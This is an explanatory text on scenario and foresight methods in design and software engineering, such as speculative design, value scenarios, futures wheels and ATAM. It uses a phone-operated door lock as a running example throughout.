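Suppose someone on the lock's design team writes, "In 2034 the maker goes bankrupt and a family can't get into its flat." Before the others can agree or disagree, they need to know how the writer means it. It could be a *forecast*, a statement of what will happen or how probable it is. The writer may mean only that this could happen and that the lock ought to cope if it does. It might also be the start of a plan to make such lockouts impossible, or an attempt to provoke an argument about whether people's access to their homes should depend on a company. Pointing out that the maker's finances are excellent would be a good reply to the forecast but a poor one to the other three.

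*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenarios by the question the user wants to answer. A *predictive scenario* answers "What will happen?", an *explorative scenario* answers "What can happen?", and a *normative scenario* answers "How can a specific target be reached?" The early scenario writers Kahn and Wiener would not have called a prediction a scenario, but many practitioners do, so Börjeson and colleagues include predictions. Designers have since added the *provocative scenario*, which they write to make people question a technology. It doesn't fit any of the three questions well.

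### Four scenarios for one lock

A predictive scenario for the lock might read:

> By the end of 2032, landlords will own between 25 and 40 per cent of our locks. Police and courts will send us about 15 requests a year for entry records.

Whoever writes a predictive scenario asserts that it will happen, or at least that it probably will. If landlords turn out to own 10 per cent of the locks when the scenario predicted a very different share, it has failed. A stated probability is harder to prove wrong, because something with a 70 per cent chance often doesn't happen. But if only 30 in 100 of the events a forecaster rates at 70 per cent occur, the forecaster is doing badly. Predictive scenarios support decisions about quantities, such as how many servers to rent or how many people to hire to answer the police.

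Börjeson and colleagues also count *what-if scenarios* as predictive. These state what will happen if a specified event occurs, for example that a tenth of owners will leave if the maker starts charging a monthly fee. That scenario is wrong only if the maker introduces the fee and a different share of owners leaves. If the maker never introduces the fee, nobody will find out whether the scenario was right.

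An explorative scenario makes a weaker claim:

> It is November 2033, and a storm has cut off the city's internet and mobile network for three days. A nurse stands outside a fourth-floor flat with a patient's insulin. The patient can't get out of bed. The nurse's phone can't reach the server, and neither can the caretaker's.

The writer claims only that this could happen, so a mild November in 2033 wouldn't make it a bad scenario. It would be bad if it were impossible, perhaps because the lock already opens over a short-range radio link, or if the designers had already allowed for everything in it. The team can use it to choose between designs by asking whether the nurse gets in with each one. This scenario is about things outside the maker's control, but designers can also explore their own choices, for example by asking what landlords might do if the maker started to advertise to them.

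Explorative scenarios usually come in sets. OTexts' *Scenario forecasting*, a section of an online textbook, explains that each scenario may have a low probability, whereas people who forecast by other kinds of expert judgement try to describe a likely outcome. Planners often present a best, a middle and a worst case. This is risky because a busy manager may well take the middle case for the forecast.

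A normative scenario starts from a target and works back to the present, a procedure called *backcasting*:

> By 2045, nobody in the country gets locked out when a company fails. The last locks that needed a server wore out in 2044, fifteen years after housing associations stopped buying them. The associations could stop because four makers had agreed in 2027 on a standard way to open a lock without a server.

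This writer claims that the target is worth reaching and that these steps would lead to it, and either claim can be wrong. The target would need changing if tenants cared more about the log than about lockouts. The steps might also be insufficient. For example, a plan that promised the same result by 2035 would fail because a lock bought in 2029 should last until 2044. Normative scenarios help a company decide what to do first, such as whether to send an engineer to the standards meeting. Börjeson and colleagues distinguish plans that preserve the present system, such as a fund to keep defunct companies' servers running, from plans that transform it, such as the scenario above.

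The provocative scenario is the odd one out:

> The new front door is free. Anyone who wants to know when it opens can subscribe. Parents pay €3 a month, landlords €5 and former partners €9.

The writer of this scenario is claiming that a company which stores entry records already has a product that all these people might want to buy. The writer doesn't expect the price list to appear in a shop. The scenario fails if readers are indifferent to it, or if they spend their time discussing whether €9 is too much. It can help designers decide what to argue about before they write the requirements, though not which lock to build. That argument might lead to a rule that only residents can grant access to the log.

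*Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two traditions that produce most of these scenarios. *Speculative design* uses invented objects and situations to stimulate discussion of possible futures, including improbable ones. *Design fiction* relies more on storytelling and places an invented technology in a detailed social world, where people use it and have opinions about it. The leaflet with the price list could belong to either. Speculative designers often ask "what if...?", and their questions are easily confused with the what-if scenarios of Börjeson and colleagues. A speculative designer asks "What if former partners could subscribe?" to start a discussion, whereas a forecaster asks "What if we charge a fee?" to get a numerical estimate.

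### Why detail makes a story convincing and less probable

Suppose the designer who wrote about the bankruptcy adds details to the story. The maker's largest customer leaves, the maker runs out of money, no other company buys it, and the administrator switches off the server. When the family gets home, they have no other way in. Each step follows naturally from the one before, and most readers would probably find this version more believable than the bare sentence about a lockout in 2034.

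But suppose each of the five steps has an 80 per cent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all five happen is:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.33

A story in which every step is likely can still be twice as likely to be false as true. Suppose a designer describes a future in which a product's maker fails and a family is locked out of their home. If the designer adds that the family arrives at midnight with two sleeping children, the story becomes less probable. This follows from the *conjunction rule*, that two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. The rule holds here because every future in which the maker fails and the family is locked out is also one in which the maker fails.

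People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they judge a combination to be more probable than one of its parts. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, a bright and outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. When asked whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, 85 per cent chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman explained that people judge by how well each description fits Linda, and "feminist bank teller" fits her better than "bank teller".

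Some of the students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. That reading can't explain another experiment, in which nobody saw both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

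This is a serious objection to a scenario offered as a forecast. A company that prepares for the five-step bankruptcy as if it had an 80 per cent chance will set aside more than twice as much money as a 33 per cent chance justifies. A skilled storyteller makes the error worse by adding realistic details, since each one makes readers more confident in the scenario even though it lowers the probability.

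The objection is much weaker when designers use the same story to test the lock. They are asking whether the family could get in if all this happened, and the answer is the same whether the story has a 33 per cent chance or a 3 per cent chance. Detail helps here because someone told only that "the server is unavailable" can reply that people will manage somehow. When the story also includes a flat phone battery, no metal key and a caretaker who has gone home, the designers have to explain how the family would get in.

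Probability does matter when the team decides whether to pay for a remedy. In the earlier keyhole example, the keyhole cost 3 per lock and a lockout cost the resident 40. Leaving discounting aside, the keyhole is worth having if the chance of a lockout that it would prevent is above 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5 per cent. This is the chance of such a lockout from any cause. The server might go down because of a bankruptcy, a long network failure, an attack by hackers or a new owner who ends support. If there were ten unrelated routes to a lockout, each with a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26 per cent. It would be lower if the same trouble tended to cause several of them. A team that dismissed each route separately as too unlikely would wrongly leave out the keyhole.

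Normative scenarios are more likely to fail than they look, because the people who follow a plan need every step to work. If a plan has five steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of working, it will fail about two times in three. Planners can improve the odds by preparing alternatives. For instance, if the makers can't agree on a standard in 2027, the housing associations could write their own.

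Provocative scenarios escape the objection, because nobody offers them as probable. They have other troubles.

### From a flat in 2050 to a focus group about pets

In *Mitigation of Shock*, the design studio Superflux built an apartment from the year 2050, first in London and then in Singapore. Farias, Bendor and van Eekelen (2022), in *Social dreaming together*, describe how visitors entered a home that seemed familiar but that its occupants had adapted to a changed climate. A playing radio and stacked newspapers gave visitors a sense of what had happened in the meantime. The apartment also contained experimental equipment for producing food indoors, with accompanying recipe books. Superflux wanted to make climate change tangible and to help people find concrete ways to soften the shock.

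An apartment can show how several changes fit together in one person's day, which a graph of temperatures can't. But the visitors had no influence over the rooms or the future they depicted. Farias and colleagues therefore class the work as "spectatorship", which they don't consider participation. The work may have moved visitors a great deal, but their conclusions didn't feed back into the design.

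For *Problematising Upstream Technology through Speculative Design* (2015), Shaun Lawson, Ben Kirman and colleagues designed fictional gadgets that would measure the lives of cats and dogs. They extrapolated the designs from trends at the time and presented them for discussion to pet owners and experts in animal behaviour. The owners were keen on the gadgets, including ones with little scientific basis. The experts warned that such devices could make animals' lives worse, weaken the bond between people and their pets, and cause quarrels between people. Lawson and colleagues wanted to raise these problems before the products became a public concern.

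The disagreement between owners and experts is the useful result, because a company that had asked only the owners would have found strong demand and might have mistaken it for evidence of a benefit. The lock's maker could make the same mistake with the log, which buyers may like but the people they live with may not. The discussion doesn't show how either group would behave with a real device, and a fictional device can seem better than a real one because participants never see it fail.

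### Whose futures, and what comes of them

Critics have accused speculative design of being an elite pursuit. Farias and colleagues list complaints that its criticism of society is narrow, that it belongs to designers who work like artists, and that it panders to commercial interests. The researchers Christina Harrington and Tawanna Dillahunt, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, object that well-known design fictions centre on the needs of affluent white people in rich countries and rarely represent marginalised groups. Another complaint is that the work stops at speculation, and companies carry on as before once an exhibition closes.

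Many speculative designers have replied by inviting other people into the process. Farias and colleagues examined 66 projects from 2003 to 2021 that claimed to do this, and ranked the ways non-designers took part. Some contributed very little. In Edinburgh, designers interviewed eight people on walks through places that mattered to the interviewees, but alone decided how to turn the interviews into a future scenario. In a British project on ageing, elderly people attended three workshops and responded to pictures of future transport, work and services. They had no part in creating the pictures, though the designers wanted policymakers to use their responses. The designers described the project as the first use of speculative design in UK government policymaking.

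Participants had more influence in *Sankofa City*, a project in the Leimert Park neighbourhood of Los Angeles. Residents and design students worked in pairs or small teams to make rough plasticine models, develop scenarios and produce videos of the technologies they imagined. They then showed the results at a local planning meeting. Only one of the 66 projects was started by non-designers. In that project, Africatown, a community group in Seattle, led workshops in which residents and a property developer reimagined a historically Black neighbourhood. But the developer owned the land and had the final say on whether any of their ideas would be carried out.

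That case answers the complaint about elitism far better than the complaint about action, because residents can write an excellent scenario and still need the landowner's consent to act on it. Tenants with the lock would be in the same position if the maker invited them to a workshop and then sold the log to landlords anyway. Farias and colleagues found no project in which non-designers controlled the goals, the procedure and the use of the results.

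Their figures also address only part of the complaint about elitism, because they recorded how people took part but not who those people were, beyond the fact that they weren't designers. A workshop can be thoroughly participatory and still draw everyone from the designers' own community. Of the 66 projects, 55 took place in Europe or North America.

The futures that marginalised people imagine are also shaped by the present. Harrington and Dillahunt worked with young Black adults to design the futures they wanted. According to the passage that Sanchez and colleagues quote, every technology-based future contained some form of racism, because the participants found it hard to imagine technology in a world without it. This is valuable to a designer, even if it might look like a failure as a forecast or a utopia, because the participants identified a condition in which the technology would probably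 have to work.

*A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies* (Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo, 2026) reviews 32 case studies, published between 2014 and 2024, in which researchers used invented futures to discuss the ethics of a technology. Most were workshops of a few hours. For each case, the paper records whether researchers or participants explored the background, created the future, interacted with it, reflected on it and analysed the results.

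In one common pattern, researchers create a scenario or an object, participants react to it, and the researchers then identify the ethical issues from interviews or other material. In another, participants do their own research on the technology, write scenarios, discuss them and sometimes turn them into objects. They usually identify the issues themselves. The researcher-led studies mostly produced lists of risks, while the participant-led ones much more often showed what people valued.

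For the lock, researchers might show tenants a fictional letter in which the landlord comments on their visitors, and then list the dangers the tenants mention. That list would lead to better passwords. If the tenants wrote the letter themselves, they might discuss what they want from a front door, such as not having to explain who stayed the night, and this might lead the maker to drop the log.

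Handing over control may not be what produces this difference. In both patterns, the studies that identified risks were the ones that used physical or digital objects, so the object may matter more than who is in charge. The research teams also chose their own formats, and a team that cared about values may have chosen to give participants more control. Mauri and colleagues set out to describe these processes and did not try to establish which works best. The outcomes they classify are all kinds of ethical discussion, and none is a change to a product. Their taxonomy therefore helps a team plan a better workshop but doesn't resolve the complaint that workshops rarely change anything.

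### What computing researchers use scenarios for

Provocation is only one use of scenarios in computing research. Barnett and colleagues sorted their 59 papers by main purpose:

| Main purpose | Papers | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Learn what people need and value | 22 | Social-housing tenants discuss the security of smart-home devices |
| Help marginalised groups imagine their own futures | 12 | Indigenous ovaHimba people in Namibia and Angola walk through their communities and discuss green energy |
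| Provoke ethical reflection | 10 | A teacher uses the television series *Black Mirror* in computer science classes |
| Anticipate threats | 10 | Software developers look for security problems in a role-playing game |
| Explore reactions to a new technology | 5 | Researchers examine a contraceptive implant controlled by a microchip |

None of the five purposes is to forecast. Most of the papers present several plausible futures, which puts them closest to explorative scenarios. Yet 33 of the 59 call their method speculative design, so that label is a poor guide to what a paper claims. Barnett and colleagues also contrast computing research with business and public policy. Companies mainly use scenarios to plan strategy, and officials use them to test and develop rules, while computing researchers more often want to change the technology to suit the people it affects. Computing researchers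 have written comparatively little about regulation, although a city rule requiring landlords to keep entry records could matter as much for a lock as any invention.

Of the 59 papers, 56 involved people outside the research team, but how much those people could decide varied. In 21 papers, the researchers only consulted them, for example by asking them to rank or comment on finished scenarios. In 13, participants could change what the researchers had written. In 17, they helped create the scenarios but did not have equal authority, and in five they were at least equal partners.

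The study of smart-home devices in low-rent homes is one of the 13. The researchers proposed a future technology, and tenants could adapt it and then imagine how it would work out in their own homes. The lock's designers need something close to this, because tenants know things about the building that designers wouldn't think to ask about, such as which neighbours hold each other's keys.

Barnett and colleagues count five projects that participants owned, while Farias and colleagues found none. The two reviews cover different projects and years, and Farias and colleagues also required participants to control the project's aims and the use of its results. Barnett and colleagues suggest that work with marginalised groups tended to involve deeper participation. They saw no clear pattern when they compared purposes with levels of participation, but one would be hard to see with only five papers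 at the highest level.

Two of the papers used large language models to write scenarios. In one, the researchers generated many versions to explore how a rule in the European Union's AI Act might change the harm done by a technology. A model can write a hundred lock scenarios in a few minutes, which makes it quick to vary one condition at a time. Generating more scenarios doesn't make any of them more probable, but a hundred fluent stories about the same bankruptcy could easily persuade a team that bankruptcy is the main danger.

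Most computing papers mention the future without including a scenario. Sanchez and colleagues, who include Antti Salovaara from the work on the present–future gap, searched eleven leading HCI conferences, journals and magazines from 2008 to 2023. They kept the 2,621 most cited papers that used words such as "the future" or "envision". Only 205 of these, about 8 per cent, discussed a future in any depth. Another 259 mentioned one in passing, typically in a sentence or two about how a new device would improve people's lives. One paper described battery-free devices as "likely to form the future" of physical computing. This forecast gives no date or probability, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

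The 205 fuller papers were more careful. Many explored uncertainty instead of extending a trend, and many asked how a technology would feel to the people living with it, a question traditional futures research tends to neglect. The number of such papers has grown since about 2012. But these are the field's most cited papers, so they can't show what a typical HCI researcher does.

Even in this group, few papers looked far ahead. Sanchez and colleagues found many vague references to "the long term" but few definite periods such as five years or a decade. Speculative work often extended today's technology and society in a straight line. This is a poor fit for long-lived systems. Lisa Nathan and colleagues, in one of the 205 papers, point out that people are more likely to notice how a technology interacts with its surroundings after five years than after five months. A scenario about the lock's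 first winter could include the storm and the nurse, but would end long before a landlord took over the building and began reading eight years of entries.

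## Methods for tracing the consequences of a design

A designer could get from the lock's first winter to the landlord's eight years of entries by adding one event at a time, but people who extend a story this way can easily stay close to whatever they thought of first. Researchers have therefore developed procedures that take them further. Writers of *value scenarios* start from the people a technology will affect, including those who never use it. Groups who draw a *futures wheel* start from a single change and ask what it might lead to. Engineers who evaluate a *software architecture*, the overall structure of a program, start from events the program will have to handle.

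### A father, a son and a tracking app

Nathan, Klasnja and Friedman introduced value scenarios in 2007. They belong to *value sensitive design*, an approach in which designers consider what matters to people, especially morally, throughout a project. The scenario-based design of the 1990s concentrated on particular features and the immediate situation in which somebody uses them. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, list what the writer of a value scenario should bring out as well:

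- the consequences for people who use the technology and for people who don't
- the values at stake, such as privacy or trust
- what happens when a great many people use it
- its indirect effects
- what happens when people use it for a long time
- its systemic effects, such as changes in markets, laws or customs

Before writing anything, the designers list the people concerned. A *direct stakeholder* uses the technology, and an *indirect stakeholder* is affected by it without using it. With a door lock that opens by phone, a tenant who uses it is a direct stakeholder, and an overnight guest whose visit appears in its log is an indirect one. Some people are both, such as a city planner who uses a traffic simulation and lives beside one of the simulated roads.

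Friedman and colleagues advise designers to think of as many indirectly affected groups as they can, then concentrate on those the technology affects strongly, particularly where there is a moral issue, and on large groups that it affects to some extent. For each group, the designers write down possible benefits and harms and the values behind them. A conflict between two values, such as a landlord's security and a guest's privacy, is a good subject for a story.

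A deck of 32 *Envisioning Cards* can help a team that runs out of ideas. Each card has a title and a picture on one side and a short design exercise on the other. The cards cover stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (how widely people use the technology). The card "Changing Hands" might prompt the lock's designers to ask who controls the account after the owner sells the flat.

Friedman and colleagues reprint a complete value scenario, "One Dad's Dilemma", which Czeskis and colleagues published in 2010. It concerns PhoneTracker, an imaginary app that lets parents secretly read a teenager's messages and switch on the phone's microphone. Paul, a widower near San Jose, trusts his 14-year-old son Ben, though they have talked less since Ben started high school. Paul's colleague Betty boasts that she used the app to find out about a wild party and keep her daughter away from it, and tells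 him that any parent who doesn't use such a tool is negligent. Paul is appalled, but after more such talk he installs it. For months he finds nothing wrong, and he rather enjoys knowing what Ben is doing. He also learns things about Ben's friend Jon that Jon's parents probably don't know, and wonders whether he should tell them. When Ben catches him looking at the app's website, he storms out. The next day Ben throws his phone away, and the two are never as close again.

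An ordinary design scenario could use the same father and the same app. In it, Paul wonders whether Ben has got to baseball practice, opens the website, sees him at the field and goes back to work. This scenario would help a designer lay out the map, but it leaves out Betty and Jon. Betty matters because Paul installs the app only after other parents make him feel irresponsible for not having it, and a trial with one family couldn't reveal that pressure. Jon never agreed to anything, and a designer who thinks only about customers has no reason to consider him.

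Czeskis and colleagues wrote about twenty such scenarios to prepare for a study with real parents and teenagers. Participants first imagined being the parent who uses the app, and then being in the position of Jon's parents, whose child is a friend of that parent's teenager.

The people a design affects can also write the stories. In 2011 Woelfer and colleagues asked homeless young people, and the police officers and service providers who deal with them, to write about how a mobile phone could keep a homeless young person safe. One young woman explained that a hitchhiker with a phone to her ear is less likely to attract a "weirdo". That would work even with a broken phone, which few phone designers would have thought of. A young man objected that someone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up for it later. Yoo and colleagues later gave 11 of these stories to people who had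 made models of a safer phone. Each person chose one story and either changed their model to deal with it or explained why the model needed no change.

Once designers know what people think of the options, they can use the *value dams and flows* technique to choose between them. First they drop any option to which even a small share of people strongly object (the dams). Researchers have used a threshold of around 7 to 10 per cent, though nobody has established the right figure. Then they favour the remaining options that many people find appealing (the flows).

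Suppose the lock's maker asks 100 people about storing entries for a year, and 60 like the idea while 12 strongly object. The option would win a vote, but the designers should drop it because of the strong objections. The result also depends on whom the maker asks. If 90 are landlords who don't mind and five of the ten tenants strongly object, the objectors make up only 5 per cent of the total and the designers would keep the option. The maker can avoid this by calculating the percentage for each group separately, which shows that 50 per cent of the tenants strongly object.

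Value scenarios most often go wrong because the writer controls the plot. The writer could have had Ben shrug, as a company that sold PhoneTracker probably would have. The story is therefore a reason to ask families about secret tracking, but it isn't evidence of how tracking affects them. A team can also write twenty good stories and miss the group that the product will harm most. Friedman and colleagues say that designers need better methods for identifying indirect stakeholders and deciding which to prioritize.

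### Rings of consequences

A story follows one path into the future, whereas a futures wheel shows many at once. Glenn (2021), in *The Futures Wheel*, recounts inventing the method in 1971 as a student of education. It needs only paper, a pen and some imagination. Bengston (2015), in an article also called *The Futures Wheel*, describes how planners use it:

1. The organisers describe a change in a page or less and write a short version in the middle of a large sheet.
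2. They bring together people who think differently from one another, in groups of four to six.
3. Each group asks, "If this occurs, then what might happen next?" The answers, good and bad, form a ring of *first-order consequences*, which must follow directly from the change.
4. The group asks the same question about each answer to get second-order consequences, and once more to get third-order ones.
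5. Participants score the consequences, for example for how desirable and how likely they are.
6. The organisers look for bad outcomes that are likely, good ones that are unlikely, surprises, and uncertain developments that somebody should monitor.

The group should finish each ring before starting the next. Bengston warns that people who pursue one consequence straight out to the third ring fall back into thinking along a single line. Most groups stop at the third ring because anything further out is too tenuous.

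The number of consequences in a futures wheel grows quickly. If a change has five direct consequences and each consequence leads to five more, three rings contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 consequences. With twenty direct consequences, the total would be 620. The method therefore works best for narrow, well-defined changes. Bengston's example concerned northern American forests that lack young trees and will grow uniformly old. Participants found 5 first-order, 26 second-order and 122 third-order consequences. The last group included a decline in wildlife tourism as habitats change and a stronger spiritual connection between Native American tribes and big trees.

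Some patterns are visible only in the whole wheel. A chain of consequences can lead back to its starting point, as when new roads attract more drivers, who cause congestion, which leads to more roads. Consequences can also contradict each other. In a wheel drawn for the US National Security Agency about its growing dependence on software, one branch led to "more control" and another to "less control". Glenn considers this contradiction useful because it shows that managers could react to the same event in opposite ways.

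Glenn also notes that participants may mistake correlation for causation, that the finished diagram shows little about when each consequence would happen or how likely it is, and that an undisciplined group ends up with "intellectual spaghetti". Bengston and Glenn both warn against reading a wheel as a forecast. A chain of consequences, like a detailed story, becomes less probable with each added link.

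One safeguard is a *rule of unanimity*, under which a consequence goes on the wheel only if everybody finds it plausible. This keeps out nonsense, but it also lets the least imaginative participant veto a surprising consequence. Bengston prefers to admit even remote possibilities and score them afterwards. His approach seems better for designers looking for harms they haven't thought of. If someone in a meeting about door locks had suggested that an insurer might use the log to detect dementia, at least one colleague would probably have objected, and the rule would have kept the idea off the wheel.

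### From weak signals to action

Professional foresight projects can take months, and few product teams have that much time. *Reinventing the Wheel* (Epp, Moesgen and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents Future Ripples, a workshop of three to four hours built around the futures wheel. The workshop adds a search for evidence at the beginning and a discussion of what to do at the end.

Before the workshop, each participant looks for at least three trends or *weak signals*, which are small present signs of a change that could become large. In the trials, one participant's example came from talking with a teenage son about people who don't intend to have children because they are anxious about the environment. A lock designer could use the end of support for Kevo's app.

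The group then chooses a "pebble", a what-if question narrow enough to have obvious direct consequences and broad enough to have wider ones. Participants write down consequences alone for about ten minutes, present their best two or three, and agree on where each belongs. They label every consequence as social, technological, economic, environmental, political, legal or ethical, and in later rounds they try to add kinds they have neglected. After about three rounds they vote for the most positive and most negative consequences and place these on a chart of likelihood against impact. Finally, they discuss what they could do now to prevent the bad ones or take advantage of the good ones.

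Epp and colleagues developed the method in four online workshops. The participants were mostly the researchers, joined by two outside designers in the second workshop and three materials scientists in the fourth. In the first workshop, they asked what would happen if wearable technology made people more mobile and capable. One chain of consequences ended with medical staff rebelling against being replaced by data-driven health care. Another ended with more fatal accidents, because powered suits had distorted people's sense of their own bodies.

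The materials scientists asked what would happen if textiles could change their shape, look and feel. One garment could then fit many people, so owners would pass clothes on more often. But if the fabric also had a memory, it might reveal private information about its previous owner to the next one. The method is meant to find consequences like this, which a scientist trying to make a fabric stretch would have had little reason to consider. The team leader said thinking about the bigger picture helped when they presented a research proposal to people from other fields.

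The workshops also had problems. In the first, the researcher with the least experience of such exercises felt incompetent. In the second, the team divided the wheel into a sector for each kind of consequence, but this compartmentalised people's thinking so much that the team switched to labels. The materials scientists, used to simplifying problems and producing results, found open-ended speculation difficult. When they seemed stuck, a facilitator quickly added a large cluster of notes, which ended up joined to the rest of the diagram by a single link.

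The four workshops are weak evidence that the method works, because the same people designed it, tried it out and judged the results. Epp and colleagues acknowledge this and call for trials with teams that have never worked with them.

### Hugs from a distance

A larger trial followed in *Speculating the Impacts of Mediated Social Touch Technology* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Tim Moesgen, a co-author, also helped develop Future Ripples, so this trial was not independent either. *Mediated social touch* means using devices to pass a touch from one person to another over distance or time, for example to hug a partner who lives abroad. Wu and colleagues ran three workshops with 24 people. The last took place at an international conference on *haptics*, the technology of touch, and had three groups.

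| Participants | What if... | One consequence they imagined |
|---|---|---|
| 6 potential users | doctors could treat patients by remote touch, without hospitals? | Patients download and share treatment routines |
| 6 experts in biomedicine, law, psychology, ethics, dance and design | people could exchange touch at a distance? | It becomes harder to establish consent |
| 4 haptics researchers | people could learn skills such as playing an instrument this way? | Communities of teachers and learners disappear |
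| 4 haptics researchers | people could replay the touch of dead relatives? | Nobody knows who owns a recorded hug |
| 4 haptics researchers | remote touch became common between co-workers? | Bullying at work increases |

Wu and colleagues grouped the consequences into four themes: new services, artificial intelligence trained on records of touch, harassment and consent, and recorded touch that replaces live contact. Many of these concerns would also apply to other technologies, so the researchers then looked for problems specific to touch and settled on three: how to record a craftsman's skill without destroying apprenticeship, how people can consent to a remote touch, and what happens when a touch no longer ends.

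Consent is one issue the participants added. People pat a friend on the back without asking, and judge from the friend's face and posture whether the touch is welcome. A remote device removes most of these cues. If the software asked permission every time, it would protect the recipient but spoil the gesture.

Participants proposed several remedies for harassment. A device could announce a touch before delivering it and let the recipient decline. Senders could record touches in advance so that a platform had time to check them, or an "AI guardian" could filter out harmful ones. Wu and colleagues doubt that a filter could do this alone, because the same touch means different things from a friend and from a stranger. The participants had far fewer ideas about touches that people can store and replay. They could adapt existing remedies for harassment by message, but nobody has experience managing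 stored touches. Working back from a consequence to present action may therefore be hardest for the most unfamiliar consequences, which are the ones a team most needs help with.

The opening question also affected what the groups found. The potential users began with a question about a world without hospitals, but their ideas soon had little to do with touch, so the facilitators had to reword the question. The mixed group of experts talked more about consent and law than the haptics researchers did, who gave roughly equal attention to opportunities and threats. Because the groups had different questions and timetables, Wu and colleagues can't attribute this difference to the participants' professions alone.

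### Events the software has to survive

Engineers can't build directly to a value such as "respect for tenants", and a third-order consequence is hardly easier to build to. The *Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method* (ATAM), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, is a way to examine a planned system against events with measurable results. *Experience with Performing Architecture Tradeoff Analysis*, by Kazman, Barbacci and colleagues, explains that the method is meant to find where design decisions affect a quality that matters, so that engineers can spend more of their analysis and prototyping on those decisions. The analysis is done early because software has a version of the control dilemma. The Software Engineering Institute's slides about the method (2002) warn that architectural choices are easy to make but hard to change once the system exists.

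An evaluation starts with the draft design, the organisation's goals and three groups of people: trained evaluators, the designers, and representatives of those who will build, maintain or use the system. For a large system, Bass, Clements and Kazman expect 12 to 15 such representatives. They begin by turning vague wishes into scenarios with six parts. Everyone wants the lock to be "reliable", for example, but an engineer can do more with this:

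| Part of the scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Source | The administrator of the bankrupt maker |
| Stimulus | Switches off the server for good |
| Part affected | The lock's check on who may enter |
| Conditions | At night, with the family out and no metal key |
| Response | The lock opens for the family's phone |
| Measure | Within two seconds, on every attempt |

The participants rank the scenarios by importance and by how difficult they will be to satisfy. The designer explains step by step how the system would respond to each of the highest-ranked scenarios, and the others ask questions. The evaluators record risky decisions and sound ones. They also note *sensitivity points*, decisions that strongly affect one quality, and *trade-offs*, decisions that affect several.

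The bankruptcy scenario reveals a trade-off in the lock. To open without the server, the lock has to store its own list of permitted phones. But if someone steals a phone while the lock is offline, the owner can't tell the lock to reject it. The designers could limit how long a stored permission lasts after the lock's last contact with the server:

| Time limit | Residents during a three-day network failure | Residents after a bankruptcy | A thief with a stolen phone, while the lock is offline |
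|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing stored | Locked out at once | Locked out at once | Can't get in |
| One day | Locked out after a day | Locked out after a day | Can get in for up to a day |
| Seven days | Can get in throughout | Locked out after a week | Can get in for up to a week |
| No limit | Can get in throughout | Can get in | Can get in until someone changes the lock |

Only permissions without a time limit protect residents from a bankruptcy, but these are also the most useful to a thief. Changing the time limit can't solve both problems, so the designers need to add something, such as a button on the inside of the door that lets a resident delete a phone from the list.

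The Square Kilometre Array team had to design software that would turn the telescopes' raw signals into scientific data, remain maintainable for fifty years and be among the fastest ever built. Ernst and colleagues describe the last two aims as somewhat conflicting. In one of the scenarios given top priority, the connection to a regional data centre is poor for a long time, and the telescope has to keep observing, store the data and catch up later. In another, an intruder gets into the system, and staff must understand and close the security gap within a week.

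The evaluators grouped the 57 risks from the 2018 review into nine themes. The designers then changed parts of the design, improved the documentation and built prototypes. In January 2019 they passed the final review, which also used ATAM, though some of the risks were still on a to-do list.

An earlier exercise, in January 2017, found a different sort of problem. More than thirty people from ten countries spent seven days on training and on following operations, such as a normal observation, through the whole system. They discovered that one team had wrongly assumed its data would arrive with certain processing already done, an error that would have been hard for any team to find by examining only its own part.

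Evaluators can analyse only the scenarios that people propose and rank highly. The telescope's designers were interested in normal operation and were hard to engage on failures or on threats such as criminals hijacking the supercomputer to mine cryptocurrency. Ernst and colleagues add that ranking depends heavily on who takes part. The reviews also missed time-consuming problems that emerged once construction began, including which version of the operating system to use and whether contractors had the right skills. Three years after the approval, the team valued the way of working more than the documents that came out of it. Two of the authors worked for the Software Engineering Institute when it began advising the telescope team, so they are not neutral judges of the institute's method. The telescopes were not yet operating, so the case shows that ATAM can find risks but not whether it found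 the ones that will matter most.

### Three findings about one lock

Each method would lead the lock's designers to a different problem. They might write this value scenario:

> By 2036 most rented flats in the city have the lock. When Ruth looks for a new flat, the letting agent asks for her "entry summary", which her landlord can export in two clicks. It shows that somebody came in after midnight on 61 nights last year. Ruth works late shifts at a hospital, but the summary doesn't show that, and the agent chooses someone else. The next applicant comes from an old building with metal keys. He has no summary, so the agent suspects he is hiding something.

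The second applicant has never used the lock. It harms him only because so many other people have one, so a trial in thirty homes would not have revealed the problem. An ATAM evaluation could even have made the problem worse. If landlords had asked for the export, the evaluators might have written a scenario requiring the server to produce the summary within five seconds, and the lock would have passed.

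To make a futures wheel, the designers might start with "Home insurers offer a discount for locks that record entries". As a first-order consequence, insurers ask to see the log after a burglary. Residents then stop giving neighbours access, because an unexplained entry could complicate a claim. As a third-order consequence, nobody can look in on an old man who lives alone and hasn't answered his phone. Another chain forms a loop, in which more logs help insurers set prices, insurers offer bigger discounts, and more people buy the lock, which produces more logs. A writer who began with Ruth would probably not think of the old man, because he has no connection with renting.

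The story and the wheel probably wouldn't reveal the conflict between bankruptcies and stolen phones. To find it, somebody has to ask exactly where the lock keeps its list of permitted phones and what happens when it can't update that list.

The designers then have to decide which findings to act on before launch. A finding should become a design requirement if the harm would be hard to undo or if a later remedy would cost much more. Ruth's case qualifies because an agent who has seen her entries can't forget them. Under the earlier evaluation plan, the maker would begin deleting records after 30 days only if outsiders were making ten requests a year. Ruth's case is a reason to delete them on that schedule from the start. The designers can make the requirement testable by writing it as an ATAM scenario: when a landlord asks the server for a tenant's entries during normal operation, the server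 refuses every time.

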